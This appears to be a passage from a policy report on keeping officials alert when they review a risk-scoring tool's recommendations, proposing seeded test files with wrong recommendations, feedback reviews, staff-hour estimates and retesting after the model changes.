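The refresher files should go in the normal queue so that officials review them under their usual time pressure. Staff should know that such files exist but not which ones they are, and the software must block any action on them before it reaches a claimant. General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation of Patriot, described the crews' work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic. An occasional wrong recommendation, with prompt feedback on the official's decision, gives officials a reason to stay alert.

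For the quarterly feedback, reviewers should determine the right answers by the same method the office used when it first diagnosed its mistakes. Each official's sample has to include flags she dismissed and recommendations she followed.

Reviewers would read 800 decisions a year. If the tool is wrong 20 percent of the time, about 160 of these would involve wrong recommendations. That is enough to estimate the share of wrong recommendations that the whole office rejects to within about eight percentage points. But each official would have only about four, far too few to judge her by, so managers should keep these results out of personal appraisals and say so beforehand.

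If the model doesn't change, the schedule takes each official a little over five hours a year. At ten minutes per file, the reviewers need another 133 hours, so the total is about 350 hours, or a fifth of one full-time post. The office could randomly give half its staff the refresher files every month and the other half every three months, then compare the two groups' results on the six-month test to see whether the extra files are worth the time.

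The office should also compare officials' test results with their decisions in the reviewed cases. If they reject 70 percent of wrong recommendations in the test but 40 percent at work, they still have the skill. The cause of the gap is more likely to be caseload, paperwork, missing documents or blame, and another lesson would waste their time. If they reject 40 percent in both, they have lost the skill or never learned it, and they need more practice.

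Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations update their procedures and consider requalifying users when a system changes. For a risk-scoring tool, the test after a change should include errors that the new version introduces. It should also include cases that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, because officials may keep rejecting the kinds of flags they had rightly learned to doubt.
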